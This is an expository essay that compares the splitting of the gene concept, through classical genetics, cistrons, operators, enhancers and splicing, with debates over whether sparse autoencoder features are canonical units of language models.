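# How the gene split into several concepts, and whether features in language models are stable units

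## What a gene and a feature were each supposed to be

In early twentieth-century genetics, a gene was the basic unit of heredity. It was inherited, mutated and exchanged between chromosomes as a single piece, and it did one job in the organism. Molecular biologists later found that these roles do not always belong to the same stretch of DNA, and biologists now use several gene concepts. Mechanistic interpretability, the AI research field that studies what goes on inside neural networks, has its own candidate unit, the feature. A feature is roughly one meaningful element of what a network represents, such as the fact that a text is in Arabic or that a noun is plural. Researchers extract features with other, smaller networks, and they disagree about whether the results are units that the original network uses or products of the extraction.

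Both histories raise the question of whether the parts of a system exist before someone divides it or are created by the dividing. Someone who evaporates seawater recovers salt, and other methods of separation would recover the same salt. A surveyor who lays a grid over a plain gets useful plots, but a different grid would produce different ones. Early geneticists and early interpretability researchers both hoped their units would be something like the salt, present beforehand and recoverable by different methods.

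### The classical gene

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word "gene" in 1909. Hugo de Vries had already proposed "pangenes", particles that carried heredity inside the cell, and Johannsen shortened the word to drop the theory that came with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, Johannsen meant only that "something" in the gametes (the egg and sperm cells) helps to determine a property of the developing organism. He called the word "completely free from any hypothesis" (Evelyn Fox Keller's translation, quoted in *Queer Genes*, an article on genetic research into sexuality). Yet in the same sentence he described determiners that are present in "unique, separate, and thereby independent ways", which is already a fairly strong hypothesis.

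The evidence for separate units came from breeding. If a breeder crosses peas from a yellow-seeded line with peas from a green-seeded line, the second generation has about three yellow seeds for every green one. If the lines differ in two respects, yellow and round against green and wrinkled, the second generation contains all four combinations in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1, the product of two independent 3:1 splits. Thomas Hunt Morgan, whose group at Columbia University bred fruit flies, argued in *The Theory of the Gene* (1917) that whatever parents hand down must consist of elements that separate and recombine independently, and that these elements are the genes. He added that the ratios cannot be used to determine what a gene consists of or where it is.

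Morgan raised the objection that geneticists could work with visible characters alone and do without an "imaginary entity". He answered that characters and genes do not match one to one. One gene can affect several characters. Flies with the white-eye mutation also have a body pigment of altered solubility, produce fewer offspring and survive less well, and no cross ever separated these effects. Different genes can also affect the same character. Any of three genes can make a fowl white, and about 50 genes affected eye colour in the fruit fly. Only the gene behaved consistently from one cross to the next.

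Critics also charged that a geneticist who may add genes at will can explain anything. Morgan agreed, and called this the greatest danger of the procedure. The remedy was to require the same kind of evidence for a new gene as for the old ones. For example, when an unusually pale eye colour turned up among the descendants of a cross, Morgan's colleague Bridges isolated the new type and showed that a specific gene, hidden in the normal stock, passed from parent to offspring like any other.

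Geneticists then used linkage, the tendency of some genes to be inherited together, to work out where genes lie. In 1910 and 1911 Morgan found fly characters that stayed together in more than half of the offspring, but not in all. Characters controlled by independent genes would stay together in only half. Morgan's results could be explained by chromosomes, the thread-like bodies in the cell nucleus, which come in pairs and swap segments when eggs and sperm form. Morgan called this swapping crossing over. *100 years of the theory of the gene* (Liu, 2026) explains that the farther apart two genes lie, the more often a swap separates them, so the frequency of crossing over could be used to measure distance. If crossing over separates genes A and B in 5 per cent of offspring, B and C in 10 per cent, and A and C in about 15 per cent, then B lies between A and C on a line.

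Such numbers need not add up, so the fact that they fitted a line was evidence that genes lie in a row, like beads on a string. (Over long distances they fall short, because two swaps can cancel out.) The breeding ratios also put the fly's genes into four linked groups, and the microscope separately showed that the fly has four pairs of chromosomes. This is about as good as evidence gets that the groups were found rather than made, since two unrelated methods gave the same division.

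Geneticists also came to treat the gene as the unit of mutation and function. In the late 1920s Hermann Muller and others mutated genes with X-rays, which suggested that a gene was a physical object that radiation could hit. George Beadle and Edward Tatum later grew the bread mould *Neurospora* on media that supplied or lacked particular substances, to find mutants that could no longer carry out known steps of their nutrition. Their results supported the "one gene, one enzyme" hypothesis, which held that each gene takes part in making one enzyme, a protein that speeds up one chemical reaction.

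The word "gene" now covered the units of inheritance, mutation, recombination and function, though nobody had shown that these had to be the same unit. They appeared to be the same at the resolution of fly crosses, until Seymour Benzer mapped mutations within single genes of a virus. In 1957 he proposed separate names for the units, but only "cistron", for the unit of function, caught on.

Johannsen had noticed a different weakness, and described it in *Some Remarks About Units in Heredity*, an essay later than the 1909 book: "We have only seen Differences". A cross between red-eyed and white-eyed flies reveals a point at which the two stocks differ, but it doesn't reveal a part whose function is to make eyes red, just as a list of a car's breakdowns isn't a list of its components. Johannsen asked whether the units of the breeding experiments were anything more than local deviations from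 a chromosome's normal state, and suspected that no one had yet managed to divide a large central "something" in heredity at all.

### From DNA to protein

Molecular biologists seemed to settle these doubts between 1953 and 1967. A DNA molecule has two strands, each a long chain made from four kinds of chemical units called bases: A, C, G and T. An A on one strand always faces a T on the other, and a G faces a C, so each strand determines the sequence of the other. A cell copies its DNA by separating the strands and building a new partner for each.

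Proteins, which do much of the cell's work, are also chains, made from a standard set of twenty amino acids. In 1958 Francis Crick proposed that the order of the bases is a simple code for the order of the amino acids, and that the finished chain folds into its working shape by itself.

The cell decodes DNA in two steps. It first copies a stretch of DNA into RNA, a related molecule with the base U where DNA has T. This messenger RNA then travels to the ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins. In 1961 Crick and his co-workers showed experimentally that three bases stand for one amino acid, that successive triplets do not overlap, and that reading starts at a fixed point. In the same year Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added RNA made only of U to a cell-free extract and obtained a protein made only of the amino acid phenylalanine. The triplet UUU therefore stands for phenylalanine.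 By 1967 several laboratories had completed the table of what each triplet stands for.

Because the code has no commas, the starting point decides the message. Take the RNA sequence AUGUUUCCAUAA:

| Start at | Triplets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First base | AUG UUU CCA UAA | methionine (also the start signal), phenylalanine, proline, stop |
| Second base | UGU UUC CAU | cysteine, phenylalanine, histidine |
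| Third base | GUU UCC AUA | valine, serine, isoleucine |

These are the three reading frames of the strand. An open reading frame is a run of triplets from a start signal to a stop signal in the same frame, like the whole first row. Because such a run could encode a protein, biologists can look for genes by searching a DNA sequence for open reading frames, without breeding experiments. By that criterion, the human genome has about 23,000 protein-coding genes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

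The classical gene appeared to correspond to one continuous stretch of DNA, which was copied into one messenger RNA that coded for one protein chain.

### Activations, neurons and directions

Geneticists saw traits and had to infer the hidden mechanism behind them. Interpretability researchers with access to a neural network can read every number in it and still not know what its parts are.

A language model takes a text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and predicts the next token. Each of its layers produces a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation, which the next layer transforms. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares activations to the memory of a running program whose source code is lost. To understand the program, an engineer has to work out which stretches of memory form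 one variable and what each variable stands for. Olah argues that activations need the same treatment, because nobody can understand a vector with thousands of entries as a single object.

The obvious candidate for a variable was the neuron, a single entry of the vector in certain layers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) remarks that it would be "very convenient" if each neuron in an image classifier fired only for one thing, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some neurons come close, but many fire for several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. The AI company Anthropic describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and one in a vision model that is active on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

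The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Two features fit in a plane at right angles without interfering. Three fit at 120 degrees to one another, but then a feature of strength 1 along one direction registers as −0.5 along each of the others. This does little harm if later layers discard negative readings and the features seldom occur together. If two occur at once, each registers as 0.5 instead of 1. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, and any single neuron will then pick up a little of many features.

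Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, and that the usual extraction methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

The 120-degree picture also assumes that a feature is a direction, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds for a concept, then adding the right vector to an activation pushes the model's behaviour towards that concept, and the projection of an activation onto that vector measures how strongly the concept is present. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) separates two versions of the hypothesis. The weak version is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions,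 and the strong version is that all or nearly all of them are. Smith regards the weak version as well supported and the strong one as speculative, because finding many features that are directions does not show that there are no other kinds.

Smith also identifies an assumption that usually goes unstated, that each direction means one thing which a person can understand in isolation. Neither version implies this. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which is a valid variable but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A network could represent each such variable as its own direction, and a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it would be unable to interpret it. Even for a familiar concept like "dog", it is unclear whether it is one concept or a compound of the breeds.

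### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions drawn from a long list, then it should be possible to recover the list. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a large sample of another network's activations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give its equations, which in lighter notation read as follows. For an activation x,

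f = σ(E x + b)  (encoder)

x̂ = D f + c  (decoder)

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The encoder matrix E and the offsets b turn the activation into a list f of latent strengths, usually much longer than x itself. The function σ removes negative values, in its simplest form by replacing them with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the columns of D, each multiplied by the strength of its latent, plus a constant offset c. Each column is one latent's decoder direction. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty S for using many latents, and the number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the loss small on average. Some variants add a third term to revive latents that have stopped activating.

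Ideally S would count the active latents. But a count does not change under small adjustments, so it gives the training procedure no slope to follow. The standard SAE therefore penalises the sum of the strengths instead. However, halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve this penalty without changing the reconstruction. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers typically prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at 1.

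An invented example shows what the penalty does. Suppose activations have two entries, the first for "blue" and the second for "square", and the only activations that occur are (3, 0) for something blue, (0, 4) for a square, and (3, 4) for a blue square. Suppose also that λ is 0.1 and c is zero. One SAE has two latents, with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an encoder that copies the activation. A second SAE has an extra latent with the direction (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. Its encoder has the rows (1, −3/4), (−4/3, 1) and (5/3, 5/4), with offsets 0, 0 and −5. For the blue square, its latents are 3 − 3 = 0, −4 + 4 = 0 and 5 + 5 − 5 = 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which equals the original activation.

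| Activation | Two latents: strengths | Loss | Three latents: strengths | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3, 0 | 0.3 | 3, 0, 0 | 0.3 |
| (0, 4) | 0, 4 | 0.4 | 0, 4, 0 | 0.4 |
| (3, 4) | 3, 4 | 0.7 | 0, 0, 5 | 0.5 |

Both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly, so they differ only in the penalty, which is lower for the dictionary with a separate entry for blue squares. Neither term depends on how the network itself uses colour and shape. If the network's later layers read colour and shape separately, the third latent corresponds to nothing that the network computes with. Smith and Leask and colleagues make the same point with three colours and three shapes. Six latents would cover the six properties, but an SAE with more latents than that can learn nine, one for each combination.

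SAEs can still be useful. Anthropic used one to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents, including latents for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A blinded human rater found the latents much easier to interpret than the neurons, and artificially activating a latent changed the model's output in predictable ways. Anthropic also described the number of latents as a "knob" for adjusting resolution, since larger dictionaries give finer divisions. Adjustable resolution is convenient in a tool for examining a model, but it makes it harder to claim that the latents are the model's actual parts.

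### Three meanings of "feature"

Much of the literature calls the latents "features", which assumes that they are features when this should be tested empirically. The word "feature" has at least three meanings.

The most ambitious definition is that features are the primitives of the network's algorithm, the variables that would appear if someone translated the network back into a clean program. By this definition, a blue-square latent is a mistake whenever the network works with colour and shape separately. But there may be no single clean program to recover. Convincing examples of such translations come from toy networks trained on tasks such as modular addition (clock arithmetic), and even there researchers went through more than one account of how a layer did its multiplication.

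In everyday research, "feature" usually refers more loosely to a property of the input that the model represents in a form researchers can manipulate to change the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues define a feature in nearly this way, as a geometric structure among the activations that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on it. The blue-square latent may well qualify, and so may "blue" and "square", because this definition doesn't require a single correct list of features. The survey uses refusal as an example. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but this does not show that the direction is the only representation of refusal, or the whole of it.

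In theoretical work, researchers define the features in advance. Elhage and colleagues, for example, studied superposition by building small networks whose inputs were lists of features. This is a legitimate way to study how networks compress features that exist, but it cannot show that a language model has features of this kind.

Olah concedes that a satisfying definition of a feature is surprisingly hard to find. If any function of the input counts, a "car and cat detector" is as good a feature as a "car detector", although the first looks like an arbitrary mixture. If only properties that people can name count, the definition excludes anything a network represents that people have no words for. Olah prefers to describe features as the independent units into which a representation can be decomposed. This description assumes that such units exist, much as Johannsen's description of determiners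 as "separate" and "independent" did.

### Canonical units

Leask and colleagues make the most ambitious hope for features testable. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. These three conditions can also be applied to genes.

Uniqueness means there is only one such set. Two laboratories that cross the same flies should map the same genes in the same order, and two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same latents.

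A set of genes or features is complete if it leaves nothing out. Morgan admitted one exception for genes, the chloroplasts of plant cells, which are inherited outside the chromosomes, usually through the egg. Johannsen expected a much larger exception, the undivided central "something". An SAE is incomplete if a bigger dictionary picks up information that it missed.

A unit is atomic if it does not break down into smaller units of the same kind. For the classical gene, this meant that crossing over happened between genes and never inside one. A latent is not atomic if its decoder direction is a combination of simpler directions that make sense on their own. For example, a "blue square" latent might combine the directions for "blue" and "square".

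Any one of these is easy to satisfy at the expense of the others. Smith cites an observation by the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao that a wide enough SAE could learn one latent for every data point. That dictionary would be complete, but it would only copy the data without explaining it. Morgan's critics had made the same complaint about genetic factors, and Morgan could reply that each new gene had to pass the same breeding tests as the earlier ones. Standard SAE training has no such requirement. It keeps a latent that lowers the loss, and researchers have to find out afterwards whether the network uses it.

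## Regulatory DNA: mutations that act like genes but make no product

Since crosses reveal only differences, as Johannsen had noted, geneticists located a gene wherever they found a mutation. Lewis Stadler stated this rule more carefully in 1954, in a definition that Doermann (1971) quotes in *Bacteriophage T4 and Our Present Concept of the Gene*. He defined a gene as the smallest segment of the chromosome that experimenters could show "to be consistently associated with the occurrence of a specific genetic effect". He added that nobody could call this segment indivisible, because no experiment can prove that a finer division is impossible. Seymour Benzer was already working on a finer division that year.

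### Mapping the inside of a gene

Swaps within a gene are so rare that fly breeders were unlikely to see them. Benzer instead used T4, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. Standard T4 grows in two strains of the bacterium, B and K. Mutants with damage in the rII region, a small part of the viral chromosome, grow in B but not in K.

To cross two rII mutants, Benzer infected B bacteria with both at once so that the viruses' DNA could recombine, then spread the offspring on K. Any virus that grew on K had to be a standard one, assembled from the undamaged parts of the two mutants. The method could detect one such virus among a hundred million.

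In his first paper on the region, *Fine Structure of a Genetic Region in Bacteriophage* (1955), Benzer set out to extend genetics to single nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA that each carry one base. Qiao (2025), in *Benzer Phage System*, calculates the distance between the two closest mutations. The lowest recombination frequency Benzer observed was 0.013 map units, where one unit is 1 per cent. Benzer took the virus's DNA to be 200,000 base pairs long and its whole map to be 200 units, which gives 0.001 units per base pair. The two mutations were therefore about 13 base pairs apart. Later work put the map at 1,500 units, which reduces the distance to less than two base pairs. Benzer could have detected recombination ten thousand times rarer but found none, as one would expect if DNA has a smallest piece that recombination cannot cut.

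Benzer also wanted to know whether the parts of a gene lie in a row, as genes do along a chromosome. Distances were unreliable at this scale, so Benzer (1959), in *On the Topology of the Genetic Fine Structure*, used only yes-or-no results about whether recombination between two mutants could restore the standard virus. Some mutants have lost a whole stretch of DNA. Recombination can restore the standard virus if the two mutants' damaged stretches don't overlap, but not if they do, because then neither parent has the shared part intact.

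Some patterns of overlap are impossible on a line. Benzer crossed 145 mutants, though not in every possible pair, and all the results fitted on one line. He crossed 19 of them in every combination, and random results for those 19 would have had a probability of at most about 10⁻¹⁷ of fitting a line. Benzer pointed out that this rules out chance but not every kind of branched structure.

### The cis-trans test

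Recombination separates the parts of a region but doesn't show whether they do one job or several. To find out, Benzer used a test that, as Qiao notes, the fly geneticist Edward Lewis had developed. Benzer infected strain K, in which no rII mutant can grow alone, with two mutants at once. The viruses multiply if the mutants lack different functions, because each supplies what the other is missing, but not if both lack the same function.

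In the trans arrangement, the two mutations are on different DNA molecules. As a control, Benzer put both mutations on one virus's DNA molecule and infected the cell with that virus and a standard one. In this cis arrangement, the viruses always multiplied. If they multiply in cis but not in trans, both mutations must damage the same function.

Three of the mutants show how the test differs from recombination:

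| Pair in trans | Recombination between them | Result in K | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| r164 and r638 | very rare, because they lie close together | bacteria burst and release viruses | different functions |
| r164 and r168 | common when grown in B | almost no bacteria burst | same function |

The cis-trans test gives the opposite grouping from closeness on the map, which would put r164 and r638 together and leave r168 out.

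Nearly all the mutants fell into two groups, A and B. Every A mutant could make up for every B mutant, but no mutant could make up for another in its own group. A few had damage in both functions. Benzer found the same division on the recombination map, which was an independent test. All the A mutations lay to the left of a single point, all the B mutations lay to the right, and the mutants that lacked both functions had damage on both sides. Benzer acknowledged that the choice of mutants may have made the groups tidier, since the study left out "leaky" mutants that could still grow a little on K.

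Benzer named each functional unit a cistron, after the test. The recon was the smallest element that recombination can exchange, and the muton was the smallest element that produces a mutant when altered. *The Substructure of Genes*, a chapter written soon after these experiments, stresses that each is defined by an experimental operation. A geneticist finds recons by crossing, mutons by looking for altered viruses, and cistrons by putting two mutants in one cell.

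The units also differ greatly in size. Doermann reports that Benzer assigned more than 2,400 further mutants to 308 separable sites in the two cistrons, and estimated that at least 120 more sites remained to be found, based on how many had mutated only once or twice. A recon or muton is therefore about one or a few base pairs, while a cistron contains hundreds of sites.

A mutation marks one point in a gene, and the cis-trans test determines which other points belong to the same gene. This rule still holds, but only for genes that act through a product that can move about the cell. An intact A cistron on one viral chromosome helps a damaged chromosome because its product reaches wherever the cell needs it. A piece of DNA that works without making a product could not help another chromosome in this way.

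### The operator

François Jacob and Jacques Monod found such a piece of DNA while studying how *E. coli* digests lactose, the sugar in milk. The bacterium makes over 1,000 times as much of the enzyme β-galactosidase with lactose as without it, according to *Discovery of the lac System*, a chapter of a Macmillan genetics textbook. Lactose also triggers production of permease, which brings the sugar into the cell, and a third enzyme whose function is still unknown. Three adjacent genes, Z, Y and A, encode these proteins. Jacob and Monod called them structural genes because they determine the structure of proteins that do the cell's ordinary work.

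A separate regulatory gene, I, makes a protein called the repressor, which keeps the structural genes off. When lactose is available, a substance derived from it binds to the repressor and changes its shape so it no longer blocks the genes.

Jacob's Nobel lecture, *Genetics of the bacterial cell* (1965), describes the next step as an inference. If the repressor is a signal, something must receive it, and if the receiver is specific to these genes, it should be possible to mutate it. But damage to the sender and damage to the receiver would look the same, because in both cases the bacterium would make the enzymes whether or not lactose was present.

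Jacob explained the solution by describing a house with two doors, each with its own radio receiver. Two nearby transmitters send the same signal, which keeps the doors shut. If one transmitter fails, the other still keeps both doors shut. If one receiver fails, its door opens even though both transmitters are working, but the other door stays shut.

The experiment required bacteria with two copies of the lactose genes, but *E. coli* normally has one. Jacob's group used the sex factor F, a small extra piece of DNA that can pick up a fragment of the bacterial chromosome and carry it into another cell. The recipient then has two copies of that fragment and one copy of the rest of the chromosome.

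In *L'opéron* (1960), Jacob, Perrin and colleagues started with such bacteria, which had two working copies of the I gene. A mutation that broke one copy would have no visible effect, because the other would still make repressor. Mutants that made the enzymes even when there was no lactose were therefore likely to have a damaged receiver. They named the receiver the operator, O, and the mutations Oᶜ, for "constitutive", meaning always on.

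They could also tell which copy of a gene was active. Some Z mutants make a β-galactosidase that doesn't work but that antibodies can still detect, so the researchers could measure the output of both copies in the same cell. The following table shows the pattern, with + for a working version and − for a broken one:

| First copy | Second copy | Working β-galactosidase without lactose? | Working permease without lactose? |
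|---|---|---|---|
| I⁺ O⁺ Z⁺ Y⁺ | none | no | no |
| I⁻ O⁺ Z⁺ Y⁺ | none | yes | yes |
| I⁻ O⁺ Z⁺ Y⁺ | I⁺ O⁺ Z⁻ Y⁻ | no | no |
| I⁺ Oᶜ Z⁺ Y⁻ | I⁺ O⁺ Z⁻ Y⁺ | yes | no |
| I⁺ Oᶜ Z⁻ Y⁺ | I⁺ O⁺ Z⁺ Y⁻ | no | yes |

In the third row, repressor from the second copy shuts down the genes on the first, so the I gene behaves like one of Benzer's cistrons. The operator mutation in the last two rows frees only the genes on its own DNA molecule from repression. The intact operator in the other copy has no effect on them because it makes no product that could reach them. The "yes" is a simplification, since the Oᶜ mutants made less enzyme without lactose than fully switched-on bacteria do.

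The operator looks like a gene when studied with the methods of classical genetics. It mutates, descendant cells inherit the mutations, and Jacob and colleagues mapped it between Z and I. It also satisfies Stadler's definition, but the cis-trans test gives an absurd answer.

In the last two rows, a cell with Oᶜ and Z⁻ on the same molecule behaves normally, making no working β-galactosidase without lactose, but a cell with them on different molecules makes the enzyme all the time. Two mutations in one cistron show this same pattern, normal in cis and abnormal in trans, so the operator should be part of Z. The permease column shows the pattern for Oᶜ and Y⁻, so the operator should also be part of Y. Yet Z⁻ and Y⁻ make up for each other when they are on different molecules, so Z and Y are separate cistrons, and the operator would have to belong to both.

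The test gives meaningful results for mutations that destroy a product, but the operator makes no product. Jacob and colleagues therefore proposed a new unit, intermediate between the gene and the chromosome, called the operon, which consists of an operator and the genes it controls. The crosses did not show what the operator was made of, and they left open whether the repressor acts on the DNA or on a copy of it elsewhere in the cell.

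Walter Gilbert and co-workers later settled this chemically. They let repressor bind to DNA from the operon, then added an enzyme that breaks up DNA. The repressor protected the stretch it was bound to, which Macmillan says was 17 to 25 nucleotides long and lay just before Z. Each operator mutation was a change in the sequence of this stretch, and changing a single base could disrupt binding. The operator is therefore a well-defined piece of DNA, which makes it hard to dismiss as an artefact of the crosses.

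### An enhancer inside another gene

In the lac system the control site lies next to the genes it controls, so a geneticist who maps a mutation in that site also learns roughly where the genes are. In animals, a mutation's location can be a poor guide to the gene it affects. Animal genes often depend on enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity in particular tissues when the right proteins bind to them, and an enhancer can lie very far from its gene.

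The best-known example involves extra fingers and toes. The gene Sonic hedgehog (SHH) encodes a signalling protein that helps organise the embryo, including the brain and limbs. Cells on the little-finger side of the early limb release the protein, and its distribution helps determine the number and type of digits. In some families, people inherit extra digits on the thumb side as a dominant trait, so one mutated copy is enough. Geneticists mapped the trait to a region of chromosome 7 that contains a different gene, LMBR1.

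By the old rule, LMBR1 was the obvious candidate for the cause. In 2002 Laura Lettice and colleagues showed why it probably wasn't, in *Disruption of a long-range cis-acting regulator for Shh causes preaxial polydactyly*. They studied a patient whose chromosome had broken inside LMBR1 and a strain of mice with extra toes, called Sasquatch, in which foreign DNA had inserted into the mouse version of the gene. Both disruptions lay in the same intron, a stretch that the cell removes from the RNA copy before making the protein. This intron is about a million bases from SHH.

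Lettice and colleagues then used a form of the cis-trans test. They bred mice that carried both the Sasquatch insertion and a disabled copy of the Sonic hedgehog gene. The mice had extra toes when the two were on different chromosomes of the pair, but not when both were on the same chromosome. The insertion therefore acts through the copy of Sonic hedgehog on its own DNA molecule, just as an Oᶜ mutation acts on its own Z and Y.

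A year later the same group identified the enhancer itself, in *A long-range Shh enhancer regulates expression in the developing limb and fin and is associated with preaxial polydactyly*. When they attached it to a marker gene in mouse embryos, it switched the marker on in the part of the limb where Sonic hedgehog is normally active. They also found single-base changes in the enhancer in four unrelated families with extra digits, and another in a second strain of mice with extra toes. In such mice, Sonic hedgehog is also active on the thumb side of the limb, where it is normally off.

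Inheritance in families could in principle reflect some other mutation nearby, but removing the enhancer tests its effect directly. Sagai, Hosoya and colleagues removed it from mice in 2005, in *Elimination of a long-range cis-regulatory module causes complete loss of limb-specific Shh expression and truncation of the mouse limb*. The mice lost Sonic hedgehog activity in their limbs, which grew severely shortened, but they didn't have the brain defects of mice that lack the gene altogether. Together, the cis-trans test, the family mutations and the deletion leave little doubt that the enhancer regulates Sonic hedgehog.

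The old rule had already misled researchers in this same region. In 2001 Ianakiev and colleagues reported in *Acheiropodia is caused by a genomic deletion in C7orf2* that people born without hands and feet had lost a piece of LMBR1, then called C7orf2. Twenty years later Ushiki and colleagues found in *Deletion of CTCF sites in the SHH locus alters enhancer–promoter interactions and leads to acheiropodia* that the missing piece contains sites that help bring the limb enhancer into contact with SHH. The piece is not itself an enhancer. This explanation is less secure than the one for extra digits, because mice without the corresponding piece have normal limbs.

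### Obesity and the FTO gene

The rule is even harder to apply to common diseases, because each variant has a small effect and researchers cannot follow it through a family. Instead they compare the DNA of thousands of people and look for variants that are more frequent in those with the trait. *A common variant in the FTO gene is associated with body mass index and predisposes to childhood and adult obesity* (Frayling, Timpson and colleagues, 2007) reported that adults with two copies of the risk version weighed about 3 kilograms more on average than adults with none.

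The variant lies in an intron of FTO and doesn't alter the FTO protein. Researchers still focused on FTO. Fischer, Koch and colleagues found that mice without the gene were lean (*Inactivation of the Fto gene protects from obesity*, 2009). This showed that FTO can affect body weight, but not that the human variant acts through it.

Smemo, Tena and colleagues tested that separate question in *Obesity-associated variants within FTO form long-range functional connections with IRX3* (2014). Chromosomes fold, so distant stretches of DNA can touch, and they found that the region with the variants makes contact with IRX3, a gene hundreds of thousands of bases away. In samples of human brain tissue, the variants were associated with differences in the activity of IRX3 but not of FTO. Mice without IRX3 weighed 25 to 30 per cent less than normal mice. The mouse result alone proves no more about IRX3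 than Fischer and colleagues' result did about FTO, but the contacts and the brain samples favour IRX3.

In *FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans* (2015), Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues proposed that the risk version of a single base destroys a binding site for a protein that normally represses an enhancer. In cells developing into fat cells, this roughly doubled the activity of IRX3 and its neighbour IRX5, and the cells then stored more energy and burned less of it as heat. When the researchers edited that base in cells from a patient with the risk version, the activity of both genes fell and heat production recovered. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed only that base. But experiments on cultured cells cannot show how much of the difference in people's weight comes from this mechanism.

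Later studies make the 2015 result harder to interpret. Sobreira, Joslin and colleagues, in *Extensive pleiotropism and allelic heterogeneity mediate metabolic effects of IRX3 and IRX5* (2021), found several variants that affect several enhancers, in the brain as well as in fat. Zhang and colleagues, in *The rs1421085 variant within FTO promotes brown fat thermogenesis* (2023), gave mice the equivalent of the single-base risk version and got nearly the reverse of the 2015 result. These mice burned more energy as heat and resisted weight gain, and the effect depended on higher activity of FTO itself. Mice may differ from people here, but it would be premature to replace "the obesity gene is FTO" with "the obesity gene is IRX3". The same stretch of DNA may act on different genes in different tissues, and if so, no single gene accounts for its effect.

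### Leaving regulation out of the gene

A biologist can avoid these puzzles by defining a gene as the DNA that encodes a product and treating operators and enhancers as separate things that act on genes. The definition that came out of ENCODE, a project to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, does this.

There are good reasons not to count regulatory DNA as part of the gene it regulates. If we did, SHH would include a piece of LMBR1, and the operator would be part of three genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ENCODE found the regulatory sequences of a given gene to be widely dispersed. Such overlaps would therefore be common, and a list of genes would no longer divide the genome into separate pieces.

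Under the narrower definition, the gene is no longer the unit that breeding experiments detect. A family with an enhancer mutation passes on extra digits in the same ratios as any other dominant trait, and the mutation has a precise place on the genetic map. Morgan would have called it a gene. Under that definition, though, the mutation is part of neither LMBR1, where it lies, nor SHH, which it affects.

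The definition also separates a gene from much of what it does in the body. The SHH protein is the same in the brain and the limb, so biologists need the enhancer, rather than the coding sequence, to explain why one mutation gives a child an extra thumb without affecting the brain.

Gilbert later proposed to replace the cistron with the transcription unit, the stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA. Macmillan reports that the first 21 bases of the lac messenger RNA are a copy of operator sequence. The operator is therefore inside the unit if the unit is defined by copying into RNA, but not if it is defined by coding for protein.

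## Splicing: one stretch of DNA, many products

In 1977, two laboratories studying a virus that infects human cells found that its messenger RNAs each matched several separate stretches of DNA. Until then, biologists had studied genes mostly in bacteria and their viruses, where the messenger RNA matches one continuous stretch. The discovery led Gilbert to propose the transcription unit.

### The adenovirus loops

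The virus was adenovirus 2, whose DNA is about 35,000 bases long. Researchers give positions on it as percentages of that length. Berget, Moore and Sharp, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, purified the messenger RNA for hexon, the main protein of the virus's shell (*Spliced segments at the 5' terminus of adenovirus 2 late mRNA*, 1977). They mixed it with viral DNA, let the RNA pair with matching DNA, and looked at the result in an electron microscope.

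Most of the messenger RNA paired with the DNA between positions 51.7 and 61.3, but about 160 bases at its front end did not. The DNA's second strand might have displaced them, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a single strand from that region. The 160 bases still did not pair, which meant that they did not match the DNA next to the stretch that paired with the rest of the messenger.

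They then tried a longer single strand, which ran from the left end of the viral DNA to position 58.5. This time the tail did pair, and the DNA formed three loops. If neighbouring parts of the messenger match distant parts of the DNA, the DNA in between has nothing to pair with and bulges out as a loop. From left to right, the strand looked like this:

| Part of the DNA strand | Average length in bases | Paired with the messenger? |
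|---|---|---|
| Left end | 5,770 | no |
| First piece of the tail | too short to see | yes |
| First loop | 1,010 | no |
| Second piece of the tail | 80 | yes |
| Second loop | 2,350 | no |
| Third piece of the tail | 110 | yes |
| Third loop | 8,060 | no |
| Main part of the messenger, up to position 58.5 | 2,710 | yes |

The tail therefore came from three places, near positions 17, 20 and 27. DNA can also fold into loops by itself, but the researchers examined 50 such strands and found none of these loops.

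At Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Louise Chow, Richard Gelinas, Thomas Broker and Richard Roberts did a similar experiment. They paired a mixture of viral messengers with the whole viral DNA, then added single-stranded fragments from different regions to see which would stick to the loose tails. The tails matched positions 16.6, 19.6 and 26.6. Messengers for several proteins had this same tail, so the three short stretches of DNA contributed to many products. *The Making of an mRNA* (Graveley, 2014) reprints their paper with comments.

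The two groups agreed on the positions to within 0.3 per cent of the virus's length. The pieces are therefore about as well established as the gene order on Morgan's fly chromosomes. It is less clear which pieces to group as one gene.

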